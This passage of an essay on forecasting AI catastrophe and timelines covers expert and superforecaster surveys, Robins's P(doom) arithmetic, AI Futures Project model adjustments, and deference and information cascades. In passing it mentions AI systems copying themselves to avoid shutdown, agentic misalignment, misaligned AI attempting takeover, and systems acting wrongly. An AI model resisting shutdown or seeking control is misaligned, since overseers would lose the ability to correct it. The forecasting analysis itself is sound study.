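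The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing. Someone who hears only the figures for 2100 might think the sceptics considered AI harmless, but most did not.

Participants also looked for signs before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would report that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Another informative sign was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, which suggests that deference to peers was already part of why each group kept its view.

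Equal weighting gives little guidance when opinions are this far apart. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. Someone who treats both groups as peers still has to choose between these methods, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of six.

### The expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the newest risk results, from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey used the same threshold as the tournament and asked about a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best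 humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the panel experts' figures without either condition, which are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The 2050 figure is less than half the 5% given by the tournament's experts, although AI had advanced faster than most people expected in the meantime. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people. The difference shows how much expert estimates depend on who counts as an expert, not that any individual became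 less worried.

A median can also hide a lot of disagreement within a group. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who defers to the median expert therefore disagrees with many of the others.

The experts and superforecasters now largely agree on timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts expected it around 2050 and the superforecasters around 2047. The superforecasters were also slightly more pessimistic about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance, against the experts' 62%, that an AI-driven event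 would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Similarly, superforecasters in the Good Judgment study accepted most of the early steps in Carlsmith's argument but doubted the later ones.

### How individuals responded

Carlsmith wrote that the Good Judgment study had moved him somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' views. He gave three main reasons. The written arguments in their reviews had not persuaded him much. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

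The third reason is valid up to a point. A person who expects disagreement should change their mind less when it arrives. But Carlsmith recognised that he still had to lower his estimate a little, because he would have become more worried if the superforecasters had given higher numbers than his. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks there is an 80% chance that a group of forecasters will be less worried than they are. If they would rise to 14% on finding the group more worried, they have to drop to 9% on finding it less worried, because 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% is 10%. The drop would be smaller if they had been more confident that the group would be less worried.

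The first reason is weaker, as Carlsmith also saw. Good forecasters may be better than other people at judging how much each consideration matters, and that skill might not show in what they write. If so, a reader who finds their reasons unimpressive could still do well to copy their numbers. Carlsmith was least inclined to defer on his last premise, that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He considered it largely a question of ethics, and a record of predicting elections is weak evidence that someone has good values.

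One participant in the Persuasion Tournament disagreed with Carlsmith's description of superforecasters as having engaged with the arguments in some depth. They said that most of those in the tournament had not, and that in their own group "barely any arguing happened". This is one person's account of one group, but it is a reason to give more weight to the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics worked for much longer and also hardly changed their estimates.

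Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises the problem of long-term records for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He wants to know how their success declines on other kinds of questions, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. Nobody has fully answered this question for human superforecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes catastrophe forecasts from a group of AI models, so people now have another opinion to take into account. That opinion isn't independent, because the models learned from human writing that includes these same debates.

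The philosopher Toby Ord took other people's opinions into account at an earlier stage. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next century at 1 in 10. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, about a 1 in 2 chance that AI would surpass humans at almost every task in that time. He then judged for himself how likely such systems would be to take control of the future. If all the risk comes from cases in which such systems arrive, his figures imply a 20% chance of catastrophe in those cases.

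Ord therefore defers to experts on the timing but uses his own judgement about the danger. A sceptic can accept the timing he took from the experts and still reject his 20%. His estimate also depends on what experts thought when he wrote it. If Ruth replaced his 50% with the panel's 80% for AGI before 2100 and kept the 20%, she would get 16%. However, the panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, and its experts give much lower figures for catastrophe than Ord does.

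## Authors who published both a model output and a belief

Ord explained how he reached 10% for unaligned AI, but he gave no separate figure for what he would have believed without the experts. Liam Robins, a mathematics student in Washington, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have each published model outputs, final beliefs and the adjustments between them. Robins estimated the probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, but its record is more complete.

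### Robins's eleven claims

In June 2025 Robins debated Liron Shapira live. Shapira hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the probability of doom at about 50%. He had listed eleven claims and argued that anyone who does not expect doom must accept at least one of them. He calls the list the "Doom Train", and each claim is a stop where people who accept it get off.

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, said how likely he thought each claim on the list was to be true. He treated two claims as one and gave no weight to the claim that predicting doom is bad reasoning, because he thought predicting safety was just as hard. This left nine inputs, one of which he revised eleven days later and three more in August 2026.

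| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will not arrive soon | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI will not be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People will stop a misaligned AGI in time | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI will not try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
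| People can align a superintelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An aligned superintelligence will bring peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Model output** | **30.6%** | **37.5%** | **42.2%** |
| **Stated belief** | **2.76%** | **3.38%** | **17.42%** |

The claim about peace matters only if AI is aligned, so multiplying the chances that each of the nine claims is false gives too low a figure for the middle column, 5.5%. Robins's totals fit a tree with two main routes to doom. On one, a misaligned AI tries to take over and nobody stops it, which accounts for about 28 of the 37.5 percentage points. On the other, AI behaves as intended but there is a 20% chance that the future is terrible anyway, for instance because a dictator controls the AI. This adds nearly 10 points, so the output includes some of the misuse that Carlsmith's six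 premises leave out.

The 2.76% in the first post's title was Robins's belief on the day he published it. He then read a paper on "agentic misalignment" by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a conversation recorded a few weeks later, he told Shapira that the paper had lowered his probability that AI would be aligned by default, without any special effort, from 40% to 15%. This halved his probability that AI would not try to conquer the universe and raised the model output to 37.5%, which the same adjustments as before reduced to 3.38%. Robins changed the title on his own site, but the copy on the EA Forum still has the old number.

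### Three factors that were not quite Bayes factors

Robins thought 37.5% was far too high to be his final belief. He multiplied it by three numbers that he called Bayes factors:

- 0.75, because people have often predicted the end of humanity and have always been wrong
- 0.2, because superforecasters give very low probabilities of doom
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior government officials did not seem worried.

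The result is 0.375 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 3.4%.

Robins multiplied a probability of 37.5% by three Bayes factors, whose product is 0.09, and got 3.38%. He should have multiplied the odds instead. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, so applying the factors correctly gives odds of 0.054, or 5.1%. His 3.38% is odds of 0.035, which means he cut the odds by a factor of about 17, rather than the 11 implied by his stated factors.

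The mistake matters more when the model output is high. Under Robins's method, even an output of 100% would fall to 9%. Applying the factors to the odds instead would lower an output of 99% only to 90%.

Multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as averaging it with an estimate of 0% that gets 80% of the weight. Robins later described this adjustment in almost those terms, as an 80% weight on the superforecasters. On the same reading, the other two factors give weights of 25% and 40% to an estimate of 0%, and the three together give it 91%, which few people would choose if they saw it written down.

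### Evidence or discomfort

The factor for failed predictions was the hardest to justify as evidence. Shapira asked Robins to imagine one world in which humanity goes extinct in 2027 and another in which it survives for a very long time. Before 2027, people in both worlds would observe that humanity had never gone extinct, so this observation has a Bayes factor of 1 and cannot help anyone tell which world they are in. Robins agreed he had probably been wrong to call the failed-predictions factor a Bayes factor, but he still wanted to count it, at about 0.8.

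Robins could instead have trusted his argument less because of the record of failed predictions, but he would then have needed a fallback estimate. His factor in effect set that estimate at zero.

The superforecasters' opinions are evidence, and a factor of 0.2 means that their low figures were five times as likely if no catastrophe was coming as if one was. But Robins treated 0.12% as the view of superforecasters in general. The figure came from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose organisers had chosen that group of forecasters because it was sceptical. Shapira said that Samotsvety, another respected forecasting group, had reportedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%. Robins had not seen that estimate, and said he would change his mind substantially if many superforecasters turned out to be worried.

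Robins reasoned that developers and officials see the most advanced systems first and do not want to die, so they would raise the alarm if they saw a disaster coming. Their calm is evidence against a disaster only to the extent that they would do so, and it was also unclear that they were calm. Shapira pointed out that the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that former national security officials had praised a book predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone.

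The three factors also overlap. Superforecasters know that past predictions of doom have failed, and they can see how AI companies behave. If those facts contributed to their low estimates, Robins counted the facts twice, once through the superforecasters' estimates and once as separate factors.

All three factors lowered the estimate, which is a reason to suspect that Robins was partly reacting to the size of the number. Before he wrote the post, he had thought the probability was between 1% and 5%, and when Shapira asked him to set aside the mathematics and consult his intuition, he said 3%. Robins recognised that he might seem to have adjusted the estimate to fit his intuition, but he thought the same considerations had shaped that intuition in the first place, which may be true. Shapira replied that two people could easily think of further factors that would raise the estimate again,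 such as the mass extinctions in the Earth's past. Robins did not find that example convincing, but he had not listed any upward factors himself.

By the end of the conversation Robins had weakened his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his belief from about 3% to 8%. Correct arithmetic would have given 12%. His gut feeling was still about 5%.

Robins's argument gave 37.5%, while his direct judgement was 3%. He could have asked which of his nine inputs was too pessimistic, but he left them unchanged and made the whole correction afterwards, so a reader cannot tell which part of the argument he doubted.

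Shapira would have preferred a single list, with every consideration as another stop on the train. Robins defended keeping other people's opinions separate. In his example, someone reasons their way to 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, then learns that experts overwhelmingly consider them safe. That person's confidence should drop below 10%, even if they cannot find the flaw in their reasoning. Robins was right to want a separate step, because it lets a reader who trusts superforecasters less than he does change that one number and keep the rest.

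### What changed in the second year

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (August 2026), Robins revised both the argument and the adjustments. He had become more confident that AGI would arrive soon, after a year of progress in AI agents and AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics. He had also become more doubtful that intelligence brings moral goodness, because more capable systems had still done things that they admitted were wrong. These two changes alone would have raised the model output from 37.5% to 46.9%. But he now thought people were more likely to stop a misaligned AI in time, because several smaller incidents had served as warnings and drawn attention from companies and governments. That brought the output down to 42.2%.

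Robins's final belief rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, but the new inputs explain little of the increase. With the old adjustments, the new model output of 42.2% would have given a belief of 3.8%, while with the new adjustments, the old output of 37.5% would have given 15.5%. Robins says most of the increase came from changing his method, so it is mainly a correction and is weak evidence of how much more dangerous he thinks AI became that year.

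He dropped the factor for failed predictions for two reasons. Many past prophets of doom were cranks or religious zealots, whereas leading AI researchers are warning about their own field, and he could think of only one other such case, nuclear weapons. He also argued that nobody could have observed a past human extinction, so the absence of one proves nothing. The second reason does not apply to the predictions of overpopulation and worldwide totalitarianism on his original list, because people would have survived to record that those had come true.

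Robins also dropped the factor for developers and officials, and called his earlier trust in them politically naive. Developers may see the danger and still continue because they fear falling behind, or because they think the benefits are worth the risk. Developers were also no longer quiet by then, as over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help slow the pace of development.

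If calm among insiders lowers the odds of catastrophe, an alarm from them must raise the odds. For example, if insiders would stay calm 54% of the time when a catastrophe was coming and 90% of the time when it wasn't, their calm would have a Bayes factor of 0.6, the value Robins first assumed. They would then sound the alarm 46% of the time when a catastrophe was coming and 10% of the time when it wasn't, so an alarm should multiply the odds by 4.6. Robins instead raised the factor from 0.6 to 1. That is consistent if he now thinks insiders' statements are weak evidence either way, but then the statement by the 1,300 employees should not worry him much.

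Only the superforecasters remained. Robins replaced their Bayes factor with an explicit weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to their median and 40% to his own model:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

He lowered their weight from 80% partly because they had underestimated AI progress. They had put a 2.3% chance on an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July.

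Robins calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary" and notes that he could have averaged logarithmically. The averaging method affects the result more than the weight does. Averaging the log-odds with the same 60% and 40% weights gives 4.9%, close to the gut feeling he had reported a year earlier. A simple average would be that low only if he gave the superforecasters about 90% of the weight.

The two numbers in his average also describe different events. The 0.88% is the superforecasters' median probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins's tree also includes futures in which AI is aligned and things still go badly, and some of those, such as a permanent dictatorship, need not involve mass deaths. Superforecasters might give a higher figure for the broader event, but this would hardly change the average. Even if their figure were 2.4%, their median for 2100, his belief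 would rise only to 18.3%.

### An allowance for unknown mistakes

The AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding at a leading company and become superintelligent within about a year. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, co-wrote it with others. The model behind the scenario forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could match a company's whole coding staff if every member were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

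Two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his was later because he allowed for the possibility that the model was based on confused thinking, used a poor framework or left out important factors. He also gave some weight to other forecasting methods, which mostly pointed to later dates. The group published the clarification because press reports often mixed up its numbers.

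Lifland could not have said in April what was wrong with the model, but the group soon found out. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced it that December. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gave a date of December 2031 for the superhuman coder, compared with January 2027 in one version of the old model.

About two of those five years came from how the old model handled AI speeding up AI research. In that model, software progress did not get harder as researchers used up the easier ideas, and a bug exaggerated how much AI systems would help before they reached the milestone. Updated inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a limit on the computing power available for experiments each added about a year. These corrections changed the group's forecasts more than new evidence about AI had.

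### Adjustments in opposite directions

The new model forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, a slightly weaker milestone at which AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. It also forecast how long AI would then take to become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. The group publishes its members' final beliefs, labeled "all-things-considered" forecasts, next to the model outputs.

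| Forecast | Model output | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025: median for a superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025: median for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025: superintelligence within one year of an automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland, December 2025: superintelligence within three years of an automated coder | 43% | 60% |
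| Halstead, August 2026: automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026: automated coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Lifland put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's date, again mainly to allow for unknown mistakes. He made this allowance smaller than he otherwise would have because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought that a shortage of training data might slow progress more than was assumed in the model. His latest dates moved most, with a 10% chance of the milestone coming after 2085, compared with after 2062 in the model.

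Lifland adjusted the model's forecast of what happens afterwards in the other direction. The model left out the possibilities that AI would speed up the design and production of computer chips, that it would automate the rest of the economy, and that companies with a huge supply of AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power. He thought that correcting for unknown mistakes would probably make this stage slower too, but that the known omissions mattered more. He therefore doubled the odds of superintelligence within three years, raising the probability from 43% to 60%.

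The two corrections partly cancel over the whole period. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder was a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task was a year and a half earlier. To work out either number, someone who knew that he distrusted the model would also have needed to know which omissions he had in mind and which stage each one affected.

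Kokotajlo's intuition disagreed with the model. With his inputs, the model's median for an automated coder was late 2029, while he felt that the world could not be more than five years from that milestone. He decided the model was more likely to be right and mostly followed it. Robins's final belief, by contrast, matched his intuition and differed from his model's output by a factor of eleven.

Kokotajlo also wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates, but he had private information that pointed to earlier ones. He kept the median but widened the spread, raising the chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 to 9% and the chance of no AGI by 2050 to 6%. A reader who looked only at his median would miss this adjustment. Readers also cannot check how the private information affected his estimate, because he did not disclose it.

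### The 2026 updates

New evidence soon reversed much of the move towards later dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence came from METR, which measures the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time this length takes to double from five and a half months to four.

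The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected AI to automate their work even sooner. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did had to count slightly in favour.

By August the group had three ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated METR's task lengths, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Each author chose their own weights for these methods. They gave uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an automated coder, although task lengths are easier to measure. The model's probability for any date is the weighted average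 of the probabilities from the three forecasts.

A simplified version of the uplift method shows how one author's opinion can enter another author's model. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubled programmers' speed and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed of 20 times. He put the doubling time at five months, which gives

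5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months,

or about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees had suggested a doubling time of around three and a half months, even after a correction for one unusually strong AI system. That would give 15 months, or about November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the longer time because he was partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the doubling was slower.

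Kokotajlo's model output therefore contains some deference, like the 12.5% that Ruth got by putting survey answers into her own argument. The AI Futures Project discloses this, so a reader can adjust for it. Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's without that adjustment would count some of Lifland's opinion twice.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had produced it, because all the methods feed into the same model of computing power, staff and automated research, and the same people chose the inputs for each. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his inputs for that method.

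Brendan Halstead published a first set of forecasts in the same update. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Some considerations pointed to earlier dates, including signs that AI was becoming good at choosing research directions and that companies would spend more on computing power than the model assumed. But poor judgement or misalignment might make AI systems less useful as coders, and Halstead thought unknown factors should also make the forecast later.

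Both reductions are ten percentage points, but the second is larger in odds, from about 9:1 to 4:1, compared with 2.3:1 to 1.5:1 for the first. Under the formula for model error, someone who trusted the model 80% would reach Halstead's figures with a fallback of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Both fallbacks are plausible, so the two reductions are consistent with each other.

Halstead corrected the later stage inside the simulation by giving each run a maximum length for the period between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, this maximum was two, five or ten years, or no limit, with equal chances. A quarter of the runs also had a minimum of six months, in case some steps could not go faster. Other people can rerun this adjustment with different limits, which they could not do if Halstead had only said that the model seemed too slow.

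### A condition inside the final forecast

The August update also changed what "all-things-considered" meant. The forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or anyone else. The group admitted that its earlier position had been unclear, because its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns while some members had been assuming there would be none.

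The label now describes a belief that takes everything into account except a slowdown, which is one of the things most likely to delay AI. Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's 60% by January 2030 but thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date. Their forecast should be about 45%, or lower if governments are most likely to act when AI is advancing quickly. The change also makes forecasts harder to compare over time. If a member previously allowed for slowdowns, some of the apparent shift towards earlier dates came from leaving them out.

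### Whether Lifland's first adjustment was wise

In December 2025 Lifland wrote that he was glad to have pushed his forecast for a superhuman coder back to 2030, because that date now looked more accurate than the model's December 2028. He repeated this in August 2026. The group had since found faults in the old model, and they were the sort of unknown mistakes he had tried to allow for.

However, nobody had built a superhuman coder, so he was judging one forecast by later forecasts, which soon changed again. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR now estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If this is correct, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*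 that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to 75% in the summer.

Everyone who wrote the November update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. In the group's models, AI masters coding before research. If the new forecast is right, a superhuman coder will probably arrive by 2027 too, and the model outputs that Lifland adjusted in April 2025 will have been more accurate than his own forecast of 2030.

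That would not show that the old model was sound. A bug and a mistaken assumption both made its dates too early, and progress may have been fast enough to make up for them. It also would not show that Lifland was wrong to allow for mistakes. A median of 2030 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, and his allowance was reasonable given what he knew about an untested model.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about whether such adjustments help in general. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that allowing for unknown mistakes improves 60% of forecasts or only 40%. If they then learned that it improved one forecast, their confidence in the 60% figure would rise from 50% to 60%. If they learned that it did not improve that forecast, their confidence would fall to 40%.

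Lifland had also adjusted his forecast towards later dates in 2021. His median for AGI was then around 2060, partly because he suspected that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. His median was 2038 by January 2024 and 2031 by April 2025. Judged by his later beliefs, which is how he judged the 2025 adjustment, the 2021 adjustment made his forecast worse.

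## Choosing which number to state and which to act on

Ruth's independent impression is 30% and her final belief is 10%. In *Independent impressions*, Aird advises people to keep track of both numbers and make clear which one they are reporting. If a colleague asks Ruth for her probability of AI catastrophe, she should feel free to say 30%, even if people with more expertise say 3%, but she should make decisions using the 10%.

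Aird advises reporting impressions partly to avoid information cascades, in which people copy one another's conclusions and stop contributing evidence of their own. But in a reply to a reader, Aird wrote that the best choice varies with the context and that people will sometimes want to give both their impression and their all-things-considered belief.

### Counting one opinion three times

Suppose Leo studies the arguments on his own and arrives at a 20% chance of AI catastrophe. Chloe and Dev trust Leo, so they adopt his figure and tell people "20%" without mentioning him. Maya hears all three reports. She started at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and she assumes the others did too. A person who moved from there to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, must have found evidence with a Bayes factor of 2.25.

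If Maya treats the three reports as independent, she multiplies her odds by 2.25 three times:

1/9 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 1.27.

That is a probability of 56%. If she counts Leo's evidence once, her odds are 1/9 × 2.25 = 0.25, a probability of 20%. The hidden copying has made her far more worried than anyone she talked to. She couldn't have spotted the mistake from the numbers, because 56% would be correct if all three had found separate evidence of that strength.

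If Chloe and Dev checked Leo's argument and might have rejected it, their agreement is still weak evidence that it is sound. With a Bayes factor of 1.2 for each, Maya's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.36, a probability of 26%.

Averaging is safer here, since three reports of 20% still average 20%, but copying can distort an average too. If Ella independently arrives at 2%, all four reports average 15.5%, while the two independent opinions average 11%.

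Economists have studied a more extreme problem, in which people ignore their own evidence. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain it with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn whether to adopt something new. Each has a private clue that is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues. Ann follows her clue. If she adopts and Bob's clue is also positive, he adopts too. If his clue is negative, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. When both have adopted, Carol should adopt even if her own clue is negative, because Ann's clue was positive and Bob's probably was. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her clue, so everyone after her faces the same decision and makes the same choice.

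A cascade like this can start from very little evidence. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the formula Bikhchandani and colleagues give implies that people late in the line choose correctly about 75% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time using only their own clue, and almost always if they could see everyone's clues.

People who report probabilities are less likely to end up in a complete cascade. Carol could only adopt or reject, but someone with a contrary clue can say 17% instead of 20%, and others can learn from the difference. Rounding to familiar figures such as 10% weakens this protection. Reporting probabilities also doesn't prevent double counting. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which people share their exact beliefs but wrongly assume that earlier opinions haven't influenced anyone else. They then give the first few opinions far too much weight and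 become very confident even when they are wrong. In an ordinary cascade, by contrast, people know they are relying on weak evidence, so a little new information can change their minds.

Experiments suggest that this mistake is common. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) cites a field experiment in which people failed to allow for repeated information from their neighbours, and another study that found similar errors in simple settings. However, a third study found that people reasoned fairly well when they could see everything earlier participants had done. This is a reason to think Maya would have done better if Chloe and Dev had mentioned Leo.

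People may still have reason to share their final beliefs. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) compared groups whose members saw only one another's evidence with groups whose members also saw one another's choices. The groups that also saw choices learned faster and agreed more, even though in theory the choices added nothing to the evidence. Ruth's colleagues may also benefit from seeing her arguments, her 30% and her 10%.

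### What people report by default

On a discussion site for AI safety researchers, someone asked which number people give by default for P(doom). The researcher Rohin Shah answered that the number was an independent impression, but that Shah's all-things-considered belief was pretty similar. Choosing between the two therefore matters little for Shah's figure, but it changes Ruth's by a factor of three.

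The question used "betting odds" to mean a final belief, but one reader took the phrase literally. The reader pointed out that gamblers can't collect winnings after their own death, so they should treat any doom that would kill them as impossible. Anyone who uses the phrase for a final belief about extinction should expect the same misunderstanding.

Many people have no independent impression to report. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of those who gave dates for advanced AI had worked out their own views. People might be treating each other's dates as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people. Clarke worried that this would make people overconfident, and that those who never explain how they defer would never have to check whether their method makes sense. Clarke thought discussions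 of p(doom) could have the same problem.

Clarke then surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong in October 2022, asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, so a respondent who deferred to all three had less evidence than three independent views would provide.

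The survey gives Clarke's suspicion some support, but "myself" was also one of the two top answers. The respondents were volunteers, and one reader thought some might have been reluctant to admit having no view of their own. It is also unclear how much of an argument someone has to check before their conclusion no longer counts as deference.

A commenter on Clarke's first post described how people can defer without noticing. Someone hears that AI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons, and thinks the reasons persuaded them when they actually trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. Ruth can check for this by asking whether the same reasons would have persuaded her from a stranger.

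### Stating a view one would not bet on

Zach Barnett (2024) argues in *Six Roles for Inclination* that views like Ruth's 30% are worth keeping and sharing, though it may seem dishonest for her to tell people 30% when she would act on 10%. Barnett calls such views "inclinations".

In Barnett's main example, a five-person logic team chooses between two answers to each problem by majority vote. Violet is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors. If everyone copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time. If everyone votes for their own answer, the team is right about 93% of the time, because the others can outvote Violet when she is wrong.

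The example also shows that a little copying can be harmless. If only one teammate copies Violet, the team is still right about 93% of the time. Violet then controls two of the five votes, which is reasonable because she is much more reliable than the others. If a second teammate copies her, she controls the majority and the team's accuracy drops to 90%. Players can't tell how many teammates are copying her unless the others say whether they are.

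The benefit disappears if people make the same mistakes. If Violet fails only on problems that are too hard for everyone, her teammates can't correct her and should copy her. They should also copy her if she is vastly better than they are.

A similar effect occurs outside philosophy, in forecasts of company earnings. According to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, researchers studied 2,516 users of the forecasting website Estimize. When users could not see one another's estimates, their combined forecast beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, compared with 57% when they could. Seeing other estimates made individual users more accurate but made the combined forecast less accurate, because users relied less on their own information. The effect is probably weaker for estimates of AI risk, which depend less on private information.

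In Barnett's second example, a patient consults two equally good doctors, Violet and Ash, who diagnose different illnesses. When the doctors compare notes, Violet keeps her opinion, but Ash becomes unsure. A patient who hears only their final beliefs will side with Violet, but this counts her judgement twice, because her disagreement is the reason Ash is unsure. The patient should weigh the two original diagnoses equally.

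The same mistake is easy to make with Ruth's estimate. She got from 30% to about 10% by averaging her log-odds equally with a typical opinion of 3%. If someone averages her 10% with that 3% in the same way, they get 5.5%, because the 3% now has three quarters of the weight. Starting from her 30% would have given them 10%. Ruth should therefore give her impression of 30% to someone who will combine it with other people's views, and her final belief of 10% to someone who will rely on her figure alone. If she doesn't know how it will be used, she should give both.

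Barnett admits to holding a philosophical view of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already decided what to put in two boxes, and the puzzle is whether to take one or both. Barnett sincerely defends taking one box, because the arguments for it seem stronger, but would probably bet against it because many respected experts disagree. Philosophers may expect this from one another, but a journalist or a minister who hears "30%" from Ruth will probably assume that she would bet on it, so she is being honest only if she explains that she wouldn't.

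### Which number should guide action

The usual view, which Aird holds, is that people should act on their final beliefs because those beliefs use all the evidence they have. Michael Plant gave an example in a comment under *Independent impressions*. If a doctor prescribes medicine for a minor ailment, it isn't worth the patient's time to check the reasoning.

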